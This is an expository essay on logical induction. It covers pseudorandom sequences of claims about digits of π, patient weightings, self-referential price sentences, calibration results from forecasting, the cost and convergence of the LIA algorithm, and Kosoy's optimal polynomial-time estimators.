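The fifth of these numbers has 19,729 digits. A different deferral function covers days 3, 8, 256 and 2^256, so any given day can belong to a suitable subsequence. But each guarantee applies only to the long-run average over one such subsequence, not over all the days together.

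The trader in the proof starts with an imaginary dollar and holds only one position at a time. Suppose the market always charges 30 cents for claims that are true half the time. With $1, the trader buys a tenth of a share for 3 cents on day f(i) and sells it on day f(i + 1). By then an efficient program can compute the answer, so the price is close to $1 or $0, and the trader's wealth is about $1.07 or $0.97. It then stakes the same fraction of its new wealth on the next claim. After 50 wins and 50 losses it has about $6.42. Because it stakes only a fraction of its wealth each time, it can't lose more than the original dollar.

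This proof gives a limit, not just a limit point, because the trader sells each share before it buys the next. If the bias falls well below zero on infinitely many of the selected days, the trader's wealth reaches new highs on those days, even if the bias recovers in between. These highs count because they don't depend on how unsettled claims turn out. The drawback is the waiting time. With claims that take 2^n steps to settle, the trader's fourth round ends on day 2^65,536. The theorem covers even fewer days of *clusters*, since the digit for the fourth block alone takes about Ack(4, 4) steps to compute.

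In return for this sparseness, the theorem assumes nothing about randomness, and it holds even if the answers follow a pattern that no efficient program can find. In online learning, *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) also allows delayed answers. It achieves low bias on many overlapping groups of predictions by using a learning method that tolerates delays, so its guarantee is only as good as that method's regret bound.

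### Patient weightings

None of these theorems gives a price for a typical claim in *clusters*, such as the 700th sentence of the tenth block. To get one, Garrabrant and colleagues return to pseudorandomness and require a sequence to pass fewer weightings.

Let f be a deferral function. A weighting is f-patient if there is a constant C such that, for every n, the weights from day n to day f(n) add up to at most C. For *clusters*, f(n) = 10n is enough to bound the weight on each block. The second block runs from day 2 to day 11, the third from day 12 to day 111, and in general a block that starts on day s ends on day 10s − 9. Each block therefore lies between day s and day 10s, so an f-patient weighting puts a total weight of at most C on it, however many sentences it contains.

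Weighting every claim equally is not patient, since it puts a total weight of 1,000 on the fourth block and 10,000 on the fifth. Selecting only the first claim in each block is patient. The weights 1/n are also patient, since they put a total weight of about 2.3 on each late block.

Under a patient weighting, the total weight is infinite and each block receives at most C, so the latest block can no longer dominate the average, and the weighted fraction of true claims covers more and more digits. If the parities behave like fair coin tosses that can't be predicted when the weights are chosen, the standard error of this fraction is at most √(C/(4W)), where W is the total weight so far. With one claim per block, the standard error is 0.1 after 25 blocks and 0.01 after 2,500. As W grows, the fraction approaches one half.

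Theorem 4.4.5 also lets the frequency vary from claim to claim. Suppose an efficiently written formula computes rational probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … from the prices so far. A sequence of claims is varied pseudorandom, relative to f, if the weighted average of pᵢ − tᵢ approaches zero for every f-patient generable divergent weighting. If an efficiently computable sequence of decidable claims meets this condition for some f, the difference between the price of the nth claim on day n and pₙ approaches zero. If the digits' parities are hard to predict, the theorem with pₙ = 1/2 for every n implies that the price of the nth *clusters* claim on day n approaches 50 cents, including for claims in the middle of a block.

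The proof reuses the trader that bought cheap claims about the digits of π and never held more than one unsettled share, with one change. The trader now counts a share bought on day i as unsettled until at least day f(i), even if the claim settles sooner. In *clusters*, it therefore never buys more than one share per block. Without this limit, it could spend $400 on the fourth block and $4,000 on the fifth, at 40 cents a share, and lose all of it if both digits were odd.

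The trader's purchases form a patient weighting, so the fraction of purchased shares that pay out approaches one half. If the price repeatedly fell to 40 cents, the trader would therefore exploit the market, by the same calculation as before.

The theorem only requires that a suitable f exists. No one has to choose f in advance or build it into the market, because the trader that uses it is already one of the efficient traders that can't exploit a logical inductor. By contrast, reweighting the losses in online learning required knowing how fast the runs of coin tosses grew. A logical inductor handles blocks of 10^(k−1) and of 10^(10^k) sentences without modification. For the longer blocks, f(n) = n^10 + 1 is large enough.

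The theorem also has one-sided versions. If the weighted average of tᵢ − pᵢ never stays below any negative number, the price can't fall below pₙ by a fixed amount infinitely often, and the same holds in the other direction. These versions cover irrational frequencies, such as the Benford frequency log₁₀ 2, even though each pₙ must be rational. We can apply one version to a rational number just below log₁₀ 2 and the other to one just above. This confines the price to the gap between them, which we can make as narrow as we like.

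### Frequencies that change from claim to claim

The frequency can also vary with n. Suppose the nth claim is that the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is less than the last digit of n. If the digits are hard to predict, the claim has a 30% chance of being true when n ends in 3 and a 90% chance when n ends in 9. Overall, 45% of the claims are true, but the sequence isn't pseudorandom with a single frequency, because a fast rule can select the values of n that end in 9. It can still be varied pseudorandom, with pₙ equal to a tenth of the last digit of n, and the prices then follow pₙ as it cycles.

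Primality is a more familiar example. Its frequency near N is about 1/ln N, which falls from 1 in 23 near 10^10 to 1 in 2,303 near 10^1,000. But if each claim writes its number out in full, a fast primality test lets a weighting select only the primes, so the hypothesis of Theorem 4.4.5 fails. By provability induction, the market's price approaches $1 for the primes and $0 for the rest, regardless of the frequency.

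Primality is hard for the market only when a short description specifies a number too long to write out. Suppose the nth claim is that N, the whole number formed by the first 2^n digits of π, is prime. On day 40, N has about 1.1 trillion digits. A program that runs in time polynomial in n can't write N down, and no known method would let it check even whether N ends in 5. Some short descriptions do allow such checks. For 10^(2^n) + 1, repeated squaring gives the remainder after division by a small prime in about n steps, so a fast rule can eliminate many candidates.

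The hard version has a different problem. Its frequency shrinks to zero and is about 1 in 2.4 million on day 20, but the theorem only guarantees that the difference between the price and pₙ approaches zero. A price of 1/n dollars would satisfy this, but on day 20 it would be 5 cents, about 120,000 times too high.

We can keep the frequency away from zero by asking whether there is at least one prime between N and N + ln N. If primes near N occurred independently at a rate of 1/ln N, the chance would be 1 − (1 − 1/ln N)^(ln N), or about 63%. Doubling the length of the interval raises the chance to about 86%. If a sequence used the short interval on odd days and the long one on even days, its prices would approach 63 and 86 cents respectively, provided that no patient generable weighting can pick out the intervals that contain primes. The independence of nearby primes is only a heuristic, and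 the condition on weightings is unproved here, as it is for the digits of π.

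## A sentence about its own probability

A market's prices are mathematical facts because a program computes them, so a sentence can refer to its own price. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. The truth of χₙ depends on its price, unlike the truth of a claim about the digits of π. This description of χₙ is circular, but Gödel's diagonal lemma, which logicians use to construct sentences about their own provability, turns it into an ordinary statement of arithmetic.

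Every price for χₙ differs from the true value of a share by at least 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A claim about a digit of π does have a correct price, either $0 or $1, even if nobody can work out which.

Each χₙ is decidable, since anyone with enough time can run the market's program up to day n and compare the price with 50 cents. The market can't use this method to choose the price, because the price has to be set before it can be compared. Simulating each instance takes too much computation for the digits of π, but here it is circular, so more computing power wouldn't help.

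### Why the price approaches 50 cents

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows (Theorem 4.11.2, "paradox resistance"). If the sentences use another rational threshold p between 0 and 1, the price approaches p. Unlike the theorem about the digits of π, this theorem doesn't require the sequence to be pseudorandom.

Suppose the price is 40 cents on infinitely many days. A trader who buys on those days gains 60 cents per share, because the low price makes the sentence true. If the price is 60 cents on infinitely many days, a trader who sells on those days gains 60 cents per share. Either trader would exploit the market by holding at most one unsettled share at a time.

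The buyer's orders must change continuously with the price. In the proof, the buyer orders nothing on day n if the price is 50 cents or more. Below 50 cents, the order grows linearly as the price falls, and reaches its maximum when the price is 1/n dollars below 50 cents. At 49.9 cents, the buyer orders a tenth of the maximum on day 100 and the full amount from day 1,000 on, so the market can't stay at that price either. The same argument works if 1/n is replaced by 2^(−n), or by any other positive width computable in polynomial time, so the price is within 2^(−n) dollars of 50 cents for all large enough n.

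The price can't settle at exactly 50 cents, because every χₙ would then be false and a trader could profit by selling. It can't stay just below 50 cents either, so it must keep crossing that threshold. By the recurring unbiasedness theorem, the fraction of true sentences repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one half. By the theorem on unbiasedness from feedback, the fraction converges to one half on selected days that are far enough apart for an efficient program to compute each price before the next selected day.

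Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a high-precision brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as above or below.

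### Sharp and soft tests

Suppose a market's price for these sentences alternates daily between 49.9 and 50.1 cents. The sentences are true on the 49.9-cent days and false on the others. The average price is 50 cents and half the sentences are true, so the bias over all days is zero.

A sharp test gives a day a weight of 1 if the price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. It selects only true sentences, with a bias of 0.499 − 1 = −0.501. On the remaining days the bias is +0.501. The market's prices are accurate on average, although each day's price is off by more than 50 cents.

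Now take a soft test whose weight falls linearly from 1 at 49.5 cents to 0 at 50.5 cents, a width of 0.01 dollars. The low price gets a weight of 0.6 and the high price 0.4, so the bias is

0.6 × (−0.501) + 0.4 × 0.501 = −0.100,

a fifth of what the sharp test finds. The soft test finds even less as the two prices move closer to 50 cents:

| Distance from 50 cents | Weight of low price | Weight of high price | Bias, soft test | Bias, sharp test |
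|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.100 | −0.501 |
| 0.01 cents | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.010 | −0.500 |
| 0.001 cents | 0.501 | 0.499 | −0.001 | −0.500 |

The position of the ramp also matters. If the weight is 0 at 50 cents or more and rises to 1 at 49 cents, the low price gets a weight of 0.1 and the high price gets 0. This ramp is as wide as the previous one, but it selects only true sentences. The bias is divided by the total weight, so it is again −0.501. A soft test can therefore isolate the low days if prices stay a fixed distance from 50 cents, and a market that alternated between 49.9 and 50.1 cents forever would not be a logical inductor.

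In a logical inductor, the prices converge to 50 cents, and the weights shrink as they do. Once the price is within 2^(−n) dollars of 50 cents, this second test gives day n a weight of at most 100 × 2^(−n). These weights have a finite sum, so the weighting isn't divergent and the unbiasedness theorems don't apply to it. A narrower ramp doesn't help, because the price eventually gets closer to 50 cents than any width an efficient program can compute. No continuous test that the theorems allow can select only the low days.

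### Why trades must be continuous

If sharp trades were allowed, a trader could buy a share of χₙ whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The trader would gain at least 50 cents per share at any price, so it would exploit every market and no logical inductor could exist. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that "something like continuity is strictly necessary" if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself.

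If traders' orders vary continuously with the price, the market can find a price at which the orders cancel. Suppose that at a price of P dollars the traders together order (0.5 − P)/0.01 shares of χₙ, so they buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents and do nothing at 50 cents. At a price of 50 cents, the sentence is false. After seeing many false sentences, another trader starts selling a tenth of a share whatever the price. The orders now cancel at 49.9 cents, which makes the sentence true, and the new trader loses 5.01 cents. Any trader who regularly bets on one outcome pushes the price in the direction that makes the opposite outcome true.

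When there are many sentences, the traders' order for one can depend on the prices of all the others. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the traders want to buy and lowers the price of each one they want to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the traders buy only sentences priced at $1 and sell only those priced at $0, so they can't gain, whichever sentences are true. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to such a list that the traders' combined gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

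### Forecasts that affect the outcome

Statisticians had studied the same difficulty in weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the result before the next forecast and obeys the laws of probability. A rule selects some of the days, using only information available before each day's result, including the forecast. Dawid proved that, for any such rule, the forecaster must be certain that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the proportion of rainy days among them will approach the average forecast for those days. The rule can be as narrow as selecting only days with a forecast between 29% and 31%.

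That certainty is awkward, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it, but the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. However long this continues, the forecaster must still give a 50% chance for the next day. Correcting the forecasts to fit this record would violate the laws of probability. Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some probability distribution could avoid the conflict by being calibrated on every sequence.

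*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves the claim in its title with an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. A forecast of 30% makes the chance 80%, a forecast of 80% makes it 20%, and no forecast equals the chance it produces. The rule that sets the chance has to jump somewhere (here at 50%), because under a continuous rule at least one forecast would be correct. In a simpler version, which is the weather equivalent of χₙ, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Dawid replied in the same issue with *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*.

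One way to avoid this problem is to randomize the forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which always wins if the forecaster can't randomize. Their calibration guarantee therefore relies on randomized forecasts, and also requires prompt feedback. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, write that Nature is usually assumed to see everything except the forecaster's random choices.

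One method allows only a grid of forecasts, such as 0%, 0.2%, 0.4%, up to 100%, and records how often it rains after each. Rain can't be rarer than forecast on the 0% days or more frequent than forecast on the 100% days. So unless some forecast has an exactly correct record, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher. The forecaster chooses between these two at random. If there have been 30 rainy days too many after the lower forecast and 10 too few after the higher, it picks the lower with probability 1/4 and the higher with probability 3/4. Rain would then worsen the record if the lower was picked and improve it if the higher was, and these effects nearly cancel on average. The same holds for a dry day, so even an adversary choosing the weather would gain almost nothing from either choice.

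Randomizing doesn't help with χₙ. Even if a coin toss set the price at either 49.9 or 50.1 cents, the truth of the sentence would depend on the price after the toss. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) uses the term "leaky" for forecasts that become known before the outcome is decided, and every price of χₙ is leaky in this sense.

The other solution is to soften the tests. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2004) that a forecaster can pass smoothed calibration tests on every sequence without randomizing. One way is to calculate, for each possible forecast, how far the frequency of rain after similar past forecasts was above or below what they predicted, giving the closest ones the most weight. This gap varies continuously with the forecast, so if the frequency was too high for some forecasts and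 too low for others, the gap is zero for one in between, and the forecaster announces that one. If the frequency was always too high, the forecaster announces 100%, and if it was always too low, 0%.

A little randomness restores calibration under sharp tests, according to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013). For example, the forecaster could randomly round 50% to 49.9% or 50.1%, as long as the outcome can't depend on which way the forecast is rounded.

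Like Kakade and Foster's forecaster, logical inductors rely on replacing sharp tests with continuous ones, but their guarantees cover only tests that an efficient program can generate.

### Is it a loss to give up sharp tests?

People often act on sharp thresholds. Suppose a health agency issues a warning whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is at least 50%, and the warning always prevents the outbreak. An outbreak then happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster who stays very close to 50% passes every soft test of fixed width in the long run, if outbreaks follow half the forecasts without a detectable pattern. But anyone who knows the agency's rule and the exact forecast can predict each outcome with certainty. Such feedback loops are one reason real data streams can change unpredictably, according to *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2025).

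However, no forecaster can pass the sharp test when its exact forecast decides the outcome, so failing the test is not evidence that another forecaster would do better. The agency also needs to know what will happen with and without a warning. Logical inductors can supply the equivalent information for χₙ. The sentence "χₙ is true and its price on day n is at least 50 cents" is refutable for every n, so its price approaches zero. A sentence can therefore express the sharp relationship between price and truth, even though traders can't make their orders depend sharply on the price.

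The sharp test also requires very precise prices. If the price on day 100 is within 2^(−100) dollars of 50 cents, the first 29 decimal places of its distance from 50 cents are zeros. Anyone who rounds to the nearest cent sees 50 cents every day and finds that about half the sentences are true whenever the running frequency is near one half. Gupta and Ramdas propose forecasting a narrow interval instead of an exact number, which also makes randomization unnecessary.

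For sentences that don't refer to prices, soft tests are nearly as good as sharp ones, because their widths can shrink very quickly with n. But soft tests can still miss information in the last decimals of a price. On day n, the algorithm can use any prices close enough to a fixed point, so the last decimals can be chosen freely. Someone who had already computed whether a digit of π is a 7 could encode the answer there, and the market would still be a logical inductor. Two claims could then both cost about 10 cents, with last decimals that show which one is true. At the Ackermann positions this is only a theoretical possibility, since encoding an answer requires computing the digit first.

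## What a logical inductor costs to run and how slowly it learns

The theorems about digits of π, correlated clusters and self-referential sentences hold for any market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues compute the prices of such a market with an algorithm called LIA, which has three main routines. TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one, Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose, and MarketMaker sets the prices.

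### Finding a price for one trader

MarketMaker receives the day's order as a formula before it sets any price. Suppose there is only one trader and one sentence, and at a price of P dollars the trader orders 7 − 10P shares. It buys below 70 cents and sells above. On day n, MarketMaker needs a price at which this order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whether the sentence is true or false. On day 3 the limit is 12.5 cents. MarketMaker tries one fraction after another, here in order of denominator:

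| Price | Order | Gain if true | Gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | buys 7 | $7.00 | $0 |
| $1 | sells 3 | $0 | $3.00 |
| 1/2 | buys 2 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 1/3 | buys 3.67 | $2.44 | −$1.22 |
| 2/3 | buys 0.33 | $0.11 | −$0.22 |

The fifth candidate passes, so the price on day 3 is about 67 cents. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and the search continues to 7/10, the 32nd fraction in this order.

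Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable price exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it. The proof uses a price-adjustment rule that adds the order to the price, keeping the result between $0 and $1. If we start at 50 cents and apply this rule repeatedly, the price jumps to $1, then to $0, then back to $1, and never reaches 70 cents. MarketMaker therefore searches for the price by brute force.

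MarketMaker also doesn't use the list of proved sentences, so proofs affect prices only through the traders' budgets. If the only trader buys one share of a sentence whatever its price, MarketMaker must set the price on day 3 to at least 87.5 cents, even if the sentence is false.

### Combining all the traders

Suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and has spent 60 cents on a share in a claim that is still unsettled. It then orders two shares of another claim at 50 cents each. In a plausible world where both claims are false, the trader has only 40 cents left and the new order would lose a dollar, so Budgeter reduces the order to 0.8 shares. From the next day on, Budgeter blocks all the trader's trades, because the original orders would have exceeded the budget. If a proof of the first claim had arrived in time, the trader would have had $1.40 available and could have bought both shares.

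TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit orders nothing that day. Trader number k joins on day k, in separate versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because some profitable traders must first risk more than others. TradingFirm multiplies the orders of the version with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything up. (For budgets larger than anything the trader could have spent so far, the versions are identical, so the sum is finite.)

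With these weights, all the versions together can lose at most $2. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. The version of trader k with a budget of b dollars can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is $12,288 for trader 10 with a budget of $2. The limit is finite for every trader, so none exploits the market.

### Where the time goes

With several sentences, MarketMaker has to search through combinations of prices. Suppose the firm trades ten sentences on day 10, and MarketMaker tries prices spaced 2^(−10) dollars apart. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations. For each one, MarketMaker must calculate the firm's gain under all 1,024 ways of making the ten sentences true or false, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^33 checks. A computer that made 10^18 checks per second would need about 41 million years to finish. The search can stop at the first combination that passes,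 but it may need a finer spacing if the orders change steeply with the price.

Budgeter has a similar problem, because it must account for every sentence the trader has traded since the first day. If a trader trades ten new sentences a day, it has traded 100 by day 10, and these have about 10^30 possible combinations of truth values. Budgeter can discard the combinations that contradict the proved sentences, but it has to identify them first.

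Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for LIA's running time. They note that it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, but they don't specify that order. There is also no way to limit the algorithm to one question, so someone who only wants probabilities for digits of π must still run the market for every sentence that the current traders trade.

### Settling a claim, running the market and waiting

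Avoiding per-instance simulation doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose the nth claim takes 2^n steps to settle. If the firm trades n sentences on day n, a full search over prices 2^(−n) dollars apart takes about 2^(n² + n) checks, which is more than 2^n for every n. On day 10, the search takes about 10^33 checks, while claim 10 takes 1,024 steps to settle. For these claims, computing the nth answer directly is therefore always faster than running LIA for day n.

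For claims about the digits of π at Ackermann positions, settling the claim becomes slower than the search at the fourth claim. Settling it would take at least about Ack(4, 4) steps by any known method, whereas the search on day 4 takes about a million checks. Theorem 4.4.2 therefore removes the need to settle the claim whose price we want. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for a day's prices, and it leaves open how many days pass before those prices are close to the frequency.

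Garrabrant and colleagues often write that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", meaning that the error in the price of the nth claim on day n goes to zero as n grows. The error need not be small by any particular day. Replacing a logical inductor's prices for the first 10^100 days with arbitrary numbers would still leave a logical inductor, because any trader that exploited the altered market could be rewritten, with the altered prices as constants in its program, to exploit the original market.

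LIA can start learning very late. If it lists traders in order of program length, it doesn't reach 100-bit programs until about day 2^100, much like A_{L,T}. MarketMaker assigns a price of $0 to every sentence that the firm doesn't trade, so the claims about π stay at $0 until some trader places orders for them.

The limit on each trader's gains gives a rough idea of the wait after that. Suppose, generously, that the trader that buys underpriced claims about digits of π is number 10 on the list and needs a budget of only $2. In the earlier example, its net worth is at least 0.01A − 1 dollars after it buys A shares, once the frequency of 7s among its purchases is close enough to a tenth. Since it can't gain more than $12,288, it can buy about 1.2 million underpriced shares before the market must stop offering them. But it never holds more than one unsettled share, so if claims take 2^n steps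 to settle, it may have to wait until about day 2^65,536 to buy its fifth share. Other traders may correct the price much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Why there is no general deadline

The price of every provable sentence eventually stays close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no program can bound how long this takes for every provable sentence (Proposition 5.5.1). Such a program would take a sentence and a margin of error and output a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1, if the sentence is provable.

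Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of its limit. It could then be used to decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do. One would search for a proof while computing the market's prices after the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to a value below $1, by the non-dogmatism theorem. For a small enough margin, the price after the deadline would then be more than that margin below $1. Since the price of a provable sentence converges to $1, this would show that no proof exists.

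This result doesn't rule out a deadline for a narrower family, such as the digits of π, where the known methods of computing a digit limit how long a proof has to be. But to calculate that deadline from the trader's profits, we would also need to know how soon the frequency of 7s among its purchases gets close to a tenth, which the pseudorandomness condition doesn't specify.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but leave open how to quantify it. They describe the present state as "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

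### Weaker and stronger traders

The construction also works if traders are limited to linear time instead of polynomial time, so that their number of steps is at most proportional to n, but the resulting market would lack some of the properties proved for logical inductors. Weaker traders take less computation to run but don't by themselves shorten the search for prices. For a practical version, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest limiting the subject matter, using only constant-time and linear-time traders, and finding approximate prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They call its performance an open empirical question.

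A logical inductor whose traders have more computing time can learn which sentences in a sequence are true, where a weaker one learns only how often they are true. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* takes a logical inductor and the self-referential sentences χₙ about its prices, then constructs a second logical inductor whose traders have enough time to compute those prices. The first inductor's prices for the sentences approach 50 cents, while the second's approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

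The post uses these two markets to show that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. The averaged price is about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one, so an efficient trader can buy when the price is high, sell when it is low, and gain 25 cents per share either way. The 50-cent price is therefore right only for a market whose traders can't do the longer computation.

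A market with polynomial-time traders also contains markets with stronger ones, according to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*. Its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth of these days is 2^(2^n), form a logical inductor for exponential-time traders. This works because a trader limited to 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c, is well within polynomial time when its nth order isn't due until day 2^(2^n). The algorithm doesn't need to change, but the fifth set of prices doesn't arrive until day 4,294,967,296.

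### Later theory and an implementation

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) extends the idea to claims that no finite computation can settle, such as "this infinite grid has a column that is entirely black". Judging such a claim by checking larger and larger squares in the corner of the grid can fail completely. Suppose the cell in column x and row y is black whenever x is at least y. In a square of any size, the last column is entirely black, yet every column of the infinite grid has white cells further up. Someone who learned from the squares would see the claim hold every time, even though it is false for the infinite grid. The paper proves that no simple approximation of this kind solves the problem.

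*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. It contrasts logical inductors, which assign such probabilities, with agents that search for a proof within a fixed budget and learn only whether they found one.

At least one working implementation exists. *Logical induction in Python* is a package that follows the published algorithm but puts simplicity ahead of efficiency. The user supplies one trading algorithm with each observation, rather than having the package run through all possible programs, so the prices can reflect only the patterns that those traders bet on.

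Its example run has two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, although the second sentence follows from the first. The second update swaps the two prices. The logical induction criterion allows such prices because it doesn't restrict prices on any finite number of days. The prices may also reflect the search method, since 0 and 1 are the simplest fractions to try.

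The package's documentation gives no running times or calibration tests. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many days any implementation of a logical inductor takes to learn a frequency.

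## A hard yes-or-no function on random inputs

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to an endless sequence of claims, with no limit on how long it may take to become accurate. Complexity theorists usually instead fix one yes-or-no function that takes too long to compute, draw its inputs at random, and judge an estimator by its average error over inputs of a given size. These inputs have no order, so the frequency of "yes" among them is a fixed number and can't oscillate as it does in *clusters*.

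Suppose 70% of the inputs in some group have the answer "yes", and no efficient test separates the likelier inputs from the rest. An estimator that gives 0.7 to the whole group has a squared error of 0.09 on the "yes" inputs and 0.49 on the others, so its mean squared error is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Always estimating one half gives a mean squared error of 0.25. As with a biased coin, the best constant estimate is the true frequency, 0.7, and an efficient estimator can't do noticeably better by varying its estimate from input to input. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer for input x is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Changing the estimate from 0.7 to 0.7 + s(x) changes the mean squared error by the average of s(x)² minus twice the average of s(x)(f(x) − 0.7). The average of s(x)(f(x) − 0.7) is practically zero, because otherwise s would be an efficient test that separates "yes" inputs from "no"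 inputs. The average of s(x)² is never negative, so no efficient estimate is noticeably better than 0.7.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives a general definition of such estimates. The paper opens with a friend who sees the number 7614829 on a licence plate and offers ten-to-one odds that it is composite. Since 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, Kosoy puts the chance that it is prime at about 22%, up from about 6% before checking those divisors. The bet is worth taking because this chance is above 1 in 11, even though the number is in fact composite (271 × 28,099).

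### The best efficient estimate

Kosoy's definition needs a probability distribution over inputs for each size n. An estimator P receives n and an input x, runs in time polynomial in n, and outputs a number. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q, there is a small term ε(n) such that for every n

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(n).

In the strictest version of the definition, ε(n) must shrink faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. The definition needs a term like ε(n) because a rival algorithm can store the answers for finitely many input sizes in its program.

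A second condition, often easier to use, is that the error P(x) − f(x) must be uncorrelated with every efficient test S whose values lie between −1 and 1. That is, the average of (P(x) − f(x))S(x) must be nearly zero for every such S. S may also take the estimate P(x) as an input.

To see why an optimal estimator meets this condition, suppose the average is some positive number c. For a small positive number t, the rival estimator P − tS changes the mean squared error by at most −2tc + t². Since no rival beats P by more than ε, 2tc ≤ t² + ε. Choosing t = √ε gives c ≤ √ε, so if an estimator is within 0.0001 of the best, the average is at most 0.01 for any test. The right t depends on n, so Kosoy's theorem lets estimators receive a very short extra string for each n.

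The converse follows from an identity. For any rival Q, the mean squared error of P equals that of Q, minus the average of (P − Q)², plus twice the average of (P − f)(P − Q). Because P − Q is an efficient test, the last term is nearly zero, so P does at least about as well as Q. Similarly, two estimators whose errors are nearly uncorrelated with every efficient test must nearly agree. The average of (P₁ − P₂)² is the difference between the correlations of their two errors with the test P₁ − P₂, and both correlations are tiny. The probability that a random input has the answer "yes", relative to efficient computation, is therefore essentially unique if it exists.

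Optimal estimators are also calibrated. Suppose a fraction α of the inputs receive estimates between a and b. Under mild conditions, the frequency of "yes" among them is between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 if a quarter of the inputs are in the range and 0.1 if only one in a hundred is. This bound holds at each size, whereas the recurring calibration of logical inductors only guarantees that the frequency keeps returning to the range.

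Kosoy's simplest example uses a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. The estimator receives F(x) and y, where x and y are random n-bit strings, and estimates whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. If F is one-way and never gives two strings the same value, the constant estimate 1/2 is optimal. An estimator with a noticeably lower squared error would guess the answer noticeably more than half the time, and cryptographers have proved that such a guesser could be used to invert F. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

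### When an optimal estimator exists

Every function has an optimal estimator if the estimator may use advice, a string that depends on the input size and the time limit but not on the input itself. For a limit of t steps, the advice in Kosoy's construction is the best program of at most about log t bits that finishes within t steps. Someone would have to find that program beforehand, which may take a great deal of computation or, for some functions, be impossible.

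The difficulty is that a rival may run for t² or t³ steps. Kosoy's proof works because extra time can't keep producing large improvements. If we square the time budget repeatedly, at most 25 of the squarings can reduce the best program's mean squared error by more than 0.01, because the error starts at no more than 0.25 and can't go below zero.

The existence theorem therefore uses a looser standard for the small term, which allows an estimator to be clearly worse than a rival over a number of squarings proportional to log log n. As a side effect, a function that takes n^(log n) steps to compute counts as fully known, even if no polynomial-time program can compute it, because going from n steps to n^(log n) steps takes only about log log n squarings.

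Solved instances can replace the advice if an efficient program can produce random inputs together with their answers, or with noisy estimates that are right on average. For a budget of t steps, Kosoy's second construction sets l to about log₂ t and draws l⁴ solved instances. It runs every program of at most l bits on all these instances, selects the program with the lowest mean squared error, and applies it to the new input.

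With l⁴ instances, a program's measured error is within about 1/l of its true value, except with a probability that shrinks like 2^(−c·l²) for some constant c. Since there are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs, the measurements are probably all accurate at once. The resulting estimator needs no advice if the program that supplies the instances needs none, and it is still optimal compared with estimators that use advice of logarithmic length.

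At t = 2^20, this means 160,000 solved instances, about 2.1 million programs and up to 3.5 × 10^17 steps. That is feasible on a large computer, but a 20-bit program can do almost nothing. The search includes 100-bit programs only when t reaches about 2^100. A_{L,T} and LIA are impractical for the same reason.

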